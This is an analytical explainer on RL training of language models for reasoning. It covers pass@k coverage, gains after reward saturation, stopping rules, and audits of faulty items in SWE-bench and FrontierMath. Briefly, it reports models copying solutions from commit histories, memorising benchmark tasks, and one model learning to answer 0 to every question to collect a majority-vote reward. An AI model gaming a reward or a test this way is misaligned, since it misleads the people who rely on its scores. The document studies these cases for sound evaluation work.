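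The judge also makes errors, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of attempts. If a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 2% of the time and the judge accepts 5% of those solutions, the model has a 64% chance of at least one false success in 1,024 attempts. That error would tend to help the base model, so it can't easily explain the trained model's lead. A judge that wrongly rejected sound but untidy solutions could explain it. Wen and colleagues report checking the judge by hand.

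Programs are harder to get right by luck because they must pass every test, so the crossings Yue and colleagues found in code are some of their best evidence. But Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen et al. (2025) in which a trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench, so the crossing isn't universal in code either.

### Rare successes made common

Even if RL only made rare successes common, it would still make the model more useful, because someone who asks a question usually wants one good answer. A correct solution among 256 attempts helps only if there is an easy way to find it, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

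Making rare successes more common can also raise pass@k. If training lifts a problem's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its pass@256 goes from 2.5% to 92%. Someone looking only at pass@256 might conclude that the model had learned something entirely new.

Cheng and colleagues found changes in both directions. They generated 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7. These are the results for Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics:

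| Benchmark | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after | Base model overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0%, 87.1% | 97.8%, 96.6% | Between 64 and 256 attempts |
| 2024 AIME | 15.7%, 33.5% | 90.0%, 83.3% | Between 256 and 1,024 |
| 2025 AIME | 12.0%, 24.0% | 76.7%, 83.3% | Never |
| CodeContests | 19.7%, 25.8% | 63.1%, 63.7% | Never |
| BoxNet | 3.8%, 9.9% | 34.0%, 51.0% | Never |

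Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen on mathematics and code together, and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics alone. Across the three trained models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@1024 fell in seven of the nine cases.

The AIME results are weak evidence in either direction. The whole fall on the 2024 test comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The rise on the 2025 test also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved 24 times and the other once. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,024 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in a repeat of the experiment.

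BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets. Its 100 problems give firmer evidence, since the rise from 34 to 51 solved is about 2.5 standard errors. Qwen trained on mathematics and code solved 67. Gemma's coverage rose from 16 to 30 problems even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern. On one problem, Gemma went from no correct plans in 1,024 attempts to 749. Its success rate before training was therefore below about 0.29%, with 95% confidence, so training raised it at least 250-fold.

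RL can also remove solutions that the base model often found. The base Qwen model solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. At least one of those solutions was an efficient program that sorted the inputs first. After RL on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow. The coding reward was the share of tests passed, so slow programs that handled small inputs may have earned enough reward during training to displace the efficient ones.

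### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

To see what had changed in the solutions, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. One language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped the descriptions, without being told which model had written each answer. A second language model checked the results. Different wording or arithmetic didn't count as a different strategy, but using algebra instead of trying every case did.

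The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on mathematics (95% confidence interval for the decrease, 0.38 to 0.78). On one coding question, the base model used three methods, while all 16 answers from the trained model used a single method.

Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another coding question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

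This doesn't establish that RL taught the model those strategies. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, and one used 1% of the time has an 85% chance. A second set of 16 base-model answers would show how many strategies look new by chance. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a theoretical model in which RL only changes how often the policy picks each existing strategy. This is enough to make pass@k rise on some tests and fall on others.

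### Extending coverage with a curriculum

A problem with no correct rollout gives no signal, so an obvious remedy is to help the model produce one. The Manufactoria experiment did this by giving partial credit, and the model mastered puzzles it had failed in all 128 attempts, so even 128 failures don't mark a permanent limit. Cheng and colleagues also cite ProRL as evidence that long training can broaden coverage.

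In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) add help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times, to find those it rarely or never solves. It then trains on the teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. Finally, it trains with GRPO on a selection of hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

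Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained version solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases that their base models had solved.

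These counts warrant some caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply that the base model left 53 problems unsolved, but the count lists 86. Without that model, the result is 173 of 452, which is still substantial. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after the curriculum, 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt here, and none of the 2024 AIME problems. Perhaps a length limit cut its answers short, or the answer checker misread them. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish or format an answer.

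The experiment also can't separate the effect of RL from that of imitation, because Cai and colleagues do not report a version trained on the teacher's solutions without RL. Their results support the idea that a little outside help can let a model solve new problems, but they don't show that RL extended coverage by itself.

### Reading pass@k when a run levels off

If pass@1 on held-out problems has gone flat, measuring pass@k at several checkpoints narrows down the possible causes.

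| Pass@k while pass@1 is flat | Likely state of the run |
|---|---|
| Steady and far above pass@1 | The model can reach many more solutions, but training isn't making them reliable |
| Close to pass@1 | The model solves the same problems every time and needs new material or help with the rest |
| Falling | Training is narrowing the range of problems solved, and an earlier checkpoint may be a better place to continue from |
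| Rising | The model is reaching new problems while becoming less reliable on others |

The comparison between the base and trained models depends on k. In the two-problem example, the trained model scores higher at three attempts and lower at four. Pass@k at a small k, close to the number of rollouts per problem, shows how often training can find a success to reinforce. A large k shows whether the trained model can still find rare solutions, but it takes more compute and the estimate is noisy. It is best to generate more answers per problem than the largest k to be reported, so that a single lucky answer has less effect. With one correct answer among 1,024, the estimated pass@1024 for that problem is 100%, while the estimated pass@512 is 50%.

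A model may still be able to solve a problem after its pass@k falls. If problem B's success rate had dropped to 0.5% instead of zero, its pass@256 would have fallen from 99% to 72%, but its pass@1024 would still be 99%. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so no finite number of failures can show that a solution is impossible. Failing all 256 attempts shows only that the success rate is probably below 1.2%.

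Changing the temperature can move the curve without any change to the model. Suppose a solution depends on one choice between two options, and the model picks the right one 2% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, that falls to 0.15%, and pass@256 drops from 99% to 32%. RL changes how strongly the model's probabilities favour its most likely options, so the best temperature may differ between the base model and the trained one. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the trained model was fairly stable. A fair comparison tries several temperatures for each model and keeps the output limit the same.

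On tests with guessable answers, a high pass@k may reflect only varied guesses. Removing the answer options, or using coding problems with thorough tests, makes lucky successes rarer. The successful solutions to problems that only one of the two checkpoints solves are worth reading, because there are usually few of them and they determine whether the curves cross.

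## One training example: test scores rise after the training score is full

Training can still be worth continuing after a model solves all its training problems, even though the training score has no room to rise and most groups of rollouts no longer carry a signal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single mathematics problem, and its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps after its training score was full.

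### Two problems and 1,209 problems

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The answer key lists 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. Before training, 57.8% of the model's 128 attempts gave 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% gave 12.8. The researchers copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. They repeated the experiment with a geometry problem and with a set of 1,209 problems, and averaged the scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

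| Training set | Training accuracy | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Sail problem | Full before step 100 | Rose 3.4 points from step 100 to step 1,540 |
| Geometry problem | Full before step 100 | Rose 9.9 points from step 500 to step 2,000 |
| 1,209 problems | Not yet full at step 2,000 | No significant gain after step 1,000 |

A team that relied on training accuracy would have stopped the first two runs too early and the third too late. All three runs reached nearly the same best average score, at 35.0%, 35.7% and 35.9%, up from 17.6% before training. With 7,500 problems from MATH, the best average came at the end of the run, at step 2,000, so scores don't always level off early with larger training sets.

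The sail run eventually overfit, but only on the sail problem. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's solutions to that problem began to mix the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. At step 1,860, its solutions to test problems were still readable, and its MATH500 score of 74.0% was the highest of the run.

### How much of the gain came late

Much of the total improvement came from formatting. The grader looks for a final answer in a box, and the starting model boxed its answer on only about 60% of MATH500 problems. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the grader could read, right or wrong, the MATH500 score still rose from 36.0% to about 65%. In the sail run, this kind of learning was over early:

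| Step | Answers in a box | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

After step 60, the share of boxed answers fell slightly while the score rose by 4.2 points, so better formatting can't explain the late gain. When a language model was used to grade the same answers without regard to the box, the score rose by 4.0 points.

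Noise could explain part of the rise. The 4.2-point gain is 21 problems out of 500. Its standard error would be 2.8 points if the two scores came from separate sets of problems, and is probably somewhat lower here. Wang and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and chose the one with the best average on the six test benchmarks. The 3.4-point gain ends at that checkpoint, step 1,540, so it compares an ordinary checkpoint with the highest-scoring of about 100.

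The 9.9-point gain with the geometry problem is too large to be chance, but it is measured from step 500, long after training accuracy had reached its maximum. The average score at that step was about 25.8%, below the roughly 29% reached by training with the formatting reward alone. Part of the later gain may therefore have come from the model learning to format its answers.

### What can still teach the model

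A training score that rounds to 100% can still include a few wrong rollouts. If the model solves the sail problem 99.5% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one wrong rollout 3.9% of the time, so about 5 of the 128 groups in each step still produce a gradient. At 99.9%, about one group per step does. GRPO also gives a lone wrong rollout a lot of weight. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the reward was still producing a gradient after step 100.

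Their training objective also included a small entropy bonus, which encourages more varied solutions. Some of these are occasionally wrong, and the reward then makes those variations less likely. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a solved problem therefore limits exploration, because the model can try new styles of reasoning only as long as they still lead to the right answer.

The researchers removed parts of the objective one at a time to see which mattered. One of these parts was weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each update.

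| Training objective on the sail problem | MATH500 | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty, no reward | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Reward only | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| The same with a tripled entropy bonus | 73.6% | 15.4% |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6% | 17.1% |

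The reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the entropy bonus adds about 4 points on MATH500. Weight decay makes no clear difference, unlike in grokking in small networks, where late generalization depends heavily on it. Each score comes from the best checkpoint on that test, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The timing of the gains is better evidence that variety played a role. Without the entropy bonus, the average test score improved little after step 150, about when training accuracy saturated. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added another 0.8.

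### The saturation step

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models learn most of what they will learn before the training reward is full. They define the *saturation step* as the first step t at which

r_t ≥ 0.99 × r_max

where r_t is the average training reward at step t and r_max is the highest value it reaches in the run. They leave the last 50 steps out of the search. Since the threshold depends on the run's own maximum, a run whose reward never exceeds 60% counts as saturated when it reaches 59.4%.

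The gain before saturation is the test score at the saturation step minus the starting test score. The gain after saturation is the highest test score from that step onwards minus the test score at that step.

In the main comparison, each model trained on eight problems. Rahman and colleagues first had the model attempt every candidate problem 16 times, and kept those it solved at least once but not every time. They then drew at random from different levels of difficulty. Each model therefore started with problems suited to its own ability. These are the results for mathematics:

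| Model | Saturation step | MATH500 gain before | MATH500 gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

As defined, the gain after saturation can't be negative, because the highest score includes the one at the saturation step. The researchers probably took the maximum over later checkpoints only, which would mean that every later Llama checkpoint scored lower than the one at saturation. The 1.5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math also comes from a maximum over noisy scores, and a gain calculated this way tends to be positive even when a model has stopped improving.

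Rahman and colleagues conclude that a longer rise in training reward leads to better results on new problems. The contrast between Llama and Qwen fits this conclusion. Llama gained faster before saturation, at about 0.20 points per step compared with 0.10 for Qwen2.5-Math, but stopped much sooner. The comparison between the two Qwen models fits less well. The general model saturated in little more than half as many steps as the mathematics model, yet gained more on MATH500, and an appendix puts its gain even higher, at 42.6 points. On AMC, another American mathematics competition, the mathematics model gained more, 18.7 points against 12.7.

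Learning sometimes continued after the reward saturated. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on graph puzzles, its reward saturated at step 29, but its score on one type of puzzle rose by 10.1 points before that step and by up to 7.1 after it. This is weak evidence because the whole test had only 50 puzzles, but it shows why the saturation step alone can't mark the end of useful training.

### Does the reasoning support the answer?

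A model can earn full reward on eight problems by memorizing eight answers. To check for this, Rahman and colleagues measured *reasoning faithfulness*, or whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model labelled each response 1 if the reasoning would lead to the answer given, 0.5 if it had serious gaps, and 0 if the answer didn't follow from it. A response with a wrong answer could still get a 1. At each selected checkpoint, o3 labelled 16 responses to each of eight training problems.

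Among correct responses in mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's. Llama's responses were also more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its early saturation. In science and on graph puzzles, the models had similar faithfulness rates but differed in how varied their faithful responses were, with the Qwen mathematics models showing the most variety.

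The measure depends on the judge, o3. On 16 responses, o3's labels agreed fairly well with those of two other models (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But all 16 responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while the main conclusion depends on Llama's low scores.

Memorization can't fully explain Llama's improvement either. Before saturation, its chance of solving a MATH500 problem at least once in 16 attempts rose by 18.8 points, which memorizing eight answers wouldn't achieve. It may have learned to format its answers or follow instructions better. In the sail run, the model's solutions to the training problem had become partly gibberish by the time its MATH500 score peaked, so bad reasoning on training problems doesn't always mean bad reasoning on new ones.

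Rahman and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with more training before RL. They trained the Llama-3.2-3B base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained it to imitate full reasoning for 43,500 problems. During RL on eight examples, the reward climbed for longer and test scores rose substantially. RL on eight examples didn't produce these gains when the model had learned to imitate only the final solutions to the same problems. Training before RL can therefore delay Llama's saturation. The experiment doesn't show that faithfulness itself made the difference, because the full reasoning also contained about four times as many tokens and taught the model to write longer solutions.

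### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and the same learning rate, but their setups differed in ways that probably explain most of the disagreement.

| | Wang and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | One, from a ranked list | Eight, chosen at random across difficulties |
| Entropy bonus | Yes | No |
| Length of run | Up to 2,000 steps | 496 steps |
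| Updates per step | 8 | 1 |

The length of training matters most. Rahman and colleagues made only 194 more updates after Qwen2.5-Math saturated at step 302, while the sail run had more than 11,000 updates between steps 100 and 1,540. The sail run's MATH500 score rose by only 0.6 points between steps 60 and 500. Most of the late gain came after step 500, so a study that ended soon after saturation would have missed it.

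The sail run without an entropy bonus supports the same conclusion. It also improved little after its training accuracy reached its maximum, as Rahman and colleagues found.

The size of the late gains also depends on the problem. Wang and colleagues ranked problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier run, then trained on 14 of them one at a time. One problem gave its best MATH500 score, 64.0%, at step 20, and another gave its best, 65.6%, at step 80. Both scores are about what the formatting reward achieved. The two problems whose late gains the paper highlights, the sail and geometry problems, gave their best scores after step 1,800. Randomly chosen problems would probably show smaller late gains on average.

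The two papers largely agree about Llama. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem, its average score rose by only 1.5 points, and nearly all their Llama runs began to get worse before step 200. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but could keep improving for longer when trained on 4 or 16. Learning after reward saturation is therefore well supported only for some Qwen models, on some problems, in long runs that keep the rollouts varied.

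### Stopping when the reward levels off

Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose a rule for automatically stopping expensive training runs. They propose it after training two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In all four runs, the reward rose slowly at first, then quickly, and began to level off after about 20% of the first epoch (one pass through the training problems). About 70 to 80% of the total reward gain came before that point. They recommend stopping later, at about 70 to 80% of the epoch.

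Their rule is to stop at step t when

(r_t − r_(t−k)) / (r_t − r_1) ≤ δ

Training stops when the reward gained in the last k steps is no more than a fraction δ of the reward gained since the start. If the reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.60, and 0.006 of that gain came in the last k steps, the ratio is 0.006/0.30, or 2%.

This rule can't distinguish diminishing returns from a plateau. Suppose the reward rises by the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. With k = 50 and δ = 5%, the rule stops the run at step 213, although doubling the run's length would add another 13% to the gain so far. The rule also fails when the reward stays near zero before a jump, as in the Manufactoria experiment. The numerator and denominator are then both close to zero, so whether the run stops depends on noise.

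The evidence from the first epoch is also limited because Ghosh and colleagues report training rewards but no held-out scores. They acknowledge that reward curves can flatten before the policy stops improving. On the fitted ScaleRL curve for the standard 8B run, only about a quarter of the total gain in held-out score came in the first epoch.

Someone who read the reward curve perfectly could still stop a run at the wrong time. In the geometry run, the reward reached its maximum before step 100, but the best average test score came at step 2,000. With 1,209 problems, the reward was still below its maximum long after test scores had stopped improving, so waiting for it to get there would have wasted at least 1,000 steps.

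Bad rewards make the second mistake worse. Rahman and colleagues replaced part of the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answers. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost as it had with correct answers, but its test scores were lower once half the key was wrong. In another experiment, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer among the model's rollouts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science problems learned to answer 0 to every question, which earned full reward. A rule that stops training when the reward plateaus would have stopped it only after the model had learned to do this.

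Rahman and colleagues advise checking the training reward against test scores, but they go too far in saying that if both are flat, RL has extracted all it can from the model's earlier training. In the sail run without an entropy bonus, both were nearly flat after step 150, yet adding the bonus raised the average score by 2.3 points. When both are flat, a short continuation with more varied rollouts is worth trying before giving up on the model.

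## SWE-bench and FrontierMath: scores distorted by faulty test items

A held-out score can stop rising because no correct answer can pass the items a model still fails. In 2026, audits found many such faulty items in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Developers use both to track progress.

### The cap, and how a model can exceed it

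If a share e of a test's items rejects every correct answer, a perfect solver scores 1 − e. A model that solves a share s of the sound items and passes a share m of the faulty ones scores

(1 − e) × s + e × m

Suppose 16% of the items are faulty and no model passes them, so the highest possible score is 84%. Three successive checkpoints score 76%, 80% and 82%. On the sound items, the failure rate has halved each time, from 9.5% to 4.8% to 2.4%. A team that didn't know about this limit would see a model that still fails 18% of the test and has almost stopped improving.

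A model can exceed the cap if m is above zero. It may have memorized the expected answer, guessed a requirement that the question leaves out, or made the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key.

Some faulty items accept wrong or incomplete answers. These lenient items raise the scores of imperfect models, but a perfect solver would pass them anyway, so auditors who count them in e will calculate a cap that is too low.

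### SWE-bench Verified: 82 faulty tasks out of 500

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or feature request that developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model is given the report or request and the old code, and writes a change. To succeed, the change must pass all the hidden tests, including those the developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

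The best score on these 500 then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

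In 49 of these, a solution must use a particular implementation to pass the tests. One task is to show type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that are missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests cover three. The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

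If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the maximum score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have solved about 97% of the sound tasks, and the slowdown would be almost entirely due to metric saturation.

However, OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, a model that passed them and all 418 sound tasks would score 89.8%. A model at 80.9% that passed the same 31 would have solved only about 89% of the sound tasks, leaving about 45 unsolved. The overall score doesn't show how many sound tasks a model solved. Separate scores on those tasks would, but OpenAI did not publish them.

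A score above 83.6% would therefore mean that the model had passed some of the faulty tasks. This wouldn't refute the audit, and the next step would be to find out how the model passed them.

### Evidence that models had seen the tasks

Memory is one explanation for how a model can pass tests that check for details missing from the task description. In a task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and this detail from the project's later history revealed what the hidden tests would check.

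OpenAI then searched systematically for memorized tasks. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and official fix for each task, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Another model rated how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a further check ruled out replies in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled a third fix from only the task's identification number.

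These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the models had memorized, so we can't tell how much this raised their scores. The company concludes that score gains increasingly reflect exposure to the test, but its published evidence doesn't fully support this. Exposure could plausibly account for the six-month rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, though. That rise amounts to 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 alone passed 31 that should have been nearly impossible. Earlier models may have passed some of those 31 tasks too, so we can't attribute the rise to those tasks.

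The audit would also have missed most lenient tests, because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed. A task whose tests accept bad solutions is more likely to be among the 362 that o3 passed consistently.

### SWE-bench Pro: a top score above the apparent cap

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

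OpenAI ran two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task. Both reviews found some tasks whose main fault was that their tests were too lenient, which does not affect a perfect solver's score.

| Review | Broken tasks | Mainly lenient | Cap if no broken task can be passed | Cap if the lenient ones can |
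|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 30 | 72.6% | 76.7% |
| Engineers | 249 | 69 | 65.9% | 75.4% |

The top score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passed tasks. Even after allowing for the lenient tasks, this is 26 more than the first review's cap and 36 more than the second's, so the leading model must have passed some tasks that reviewers considered unfair.

A model could have passed a strict test legitimately. Many projects follow naming habits, so a model that has read the surrounding code can sometimes guess the name the test requires. It could also have copied the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Memorization seems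 to matter less on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The reviewers may also have been too quick to call a task broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That would cap scores at between 76% and 85%, which is compatible with the top score.

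Faulty tasks can't explain the whole rise from 23.3%, however. Even if the latest model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers rejected, it must also have solved 338 others. The earlier model solved at most 170 tasks outside the rejected group, so at least 168 tasks, or 23 percentage points, of the improvement came from tasks that the engineers did not reject. Models may have memorized or copied solutions to some of these as well.

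### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level problems, Tier 4. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems for Epoch AI, a research organization. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

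In the final count, 42% of FrontierMath problems had errors. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 version corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. If every error had made the grader reject correct answers, the highest possible scores on the old version would have been 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4.

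Scores on the old version were approaching the lower of those caps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a rise on Tiers 1–3 from 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro to only 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro. To anyone who believed that 95% of the problems were sound, models would have seemed to be struggling to solve more than half. With a cap of 57%, the same scores would mean that the models solved about 87% and 91% of the sound problems.

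The same faults may have affected an earlier forecast. An October 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page argued that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, and noted that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The 57% figure is very close to the share of sound problems, but this could be a coincidence, because an error doesn't always make a problem impossible to pass.

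Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version gave similar rankings but higher scores for all models. This suggests most of the errors had penalized right answers. The corrected scores for individual models come from a secondary source, *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that quotes a leaderboard called LM Council.

| Model and problems | Before correction | After correction |
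|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |

Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise to the corrections. To check this, we can convert the percentages into problem counts, excluding the few problems that Epoch AI has made public. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.5 Pro went from about 152 solved problems to 250, a gain of 98. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems, so the corrections could account for the entire gain.

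On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 Pro went from 19 solved problems to 32, a gain of 13, and GPT-5.5 gained 12 or 13. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems, so even if both models solved all of them, the corrections would explain at most 12 of the problems each model gained. Chance or different test settings probably contributed too. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 a score of about 75% on the corrected Tier 4, which would leave slightly more of its gain unexplained.

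Comparing different models across the two versions is even riskier. The same article contrasts 88% on Tier 4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with less than 10% for Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The first score comes from the corrected version and the second predates it, so part of the difference is due to the corrections. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't have this problem, because both scores come from the corrected version.

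FrontierMath also allows a better test for contamination than asking models what they remember. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to most problems, but Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions were withheld. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither pattern is strong evidence, and they point in opposite directions. These scores also predate the corrections, so a difference in the share of faulty problems could have produced either gap.

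### Real failures among the bad labels

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether test errors account for everything models still get wrong on 15 older benchmarks, many of which researchers considered saturated. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answers in the answer keys to make "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible.

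The paper reports removing 26 of 300 sampled GSM8K questions and correcting the answer to one more, so 9% had faults, though its introduction gives 5%. One question described ten cattle stalls and then referred to "the twenty stalls". The paper also reports removing 86 of 250 questions in HotPotQA, a reading test.

The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, above the 91% that the simple cap would allow. They could have done this without memorization, because the most natural reading of an ambiguous question is often the one its author intended, so a model can still give the answer marked correct.

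For most of the 15 benchmarks, label errors accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The rest were real mistakes. On most of the platinum versions, no model available in January 2025 got everything right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. Most models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

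A score of 95% can therefore hide a consistent weakness that further training might fix. When Verma's GSM8K run levelled off, the model was still failing about 67 test problems. Reading those solutions would have shown how many were real mistakes.

### How to audit a test

The audits above start with the items that good models often fail, because faulty items are concentrated there. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong. The key may be wrong if the models agree on a different answer, and the question may be ambiguous if they disagree with each other. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page describes an error in the wording of a published sample problem, which is outside the scored set. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the grader had marked them wrong.

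Someone then has to solve the item again without being influenced by the earlier answer, because a reviewer who starts with a plausible explanation is likely to accept it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own view from the task, tests and official fix before they could use the automated analysis or the models' attempts.

Finally, the auditors correct or remove the bad items and publish new scores. Regrading saved answers is better than running the models again, because any change in score then comes from the correction alone. In January 2026, Epoch AI regraded saved answers to a Tier 4 problem that had a faulty grader. Another problem had an error in its statement, so the saved answers were useless and Epoch had to run the models again.

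Checking only failures misses tests that accept wrong solutions, so it helps to sample passes too. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks. The auditors read 50 of its 100 failures and find that 30 come from tasks that reject correct solutions, which suggests 60 such tasks among all the failures. They also read 50 of its passes and find 3 wrong solutions, which suggests 24 among all the passes. The model has solved about 376 of 440 fair tasks, or 85%, compared with a raw score of 80%. Checking only failures would have given an estimate of 400 of 440, or 91%.

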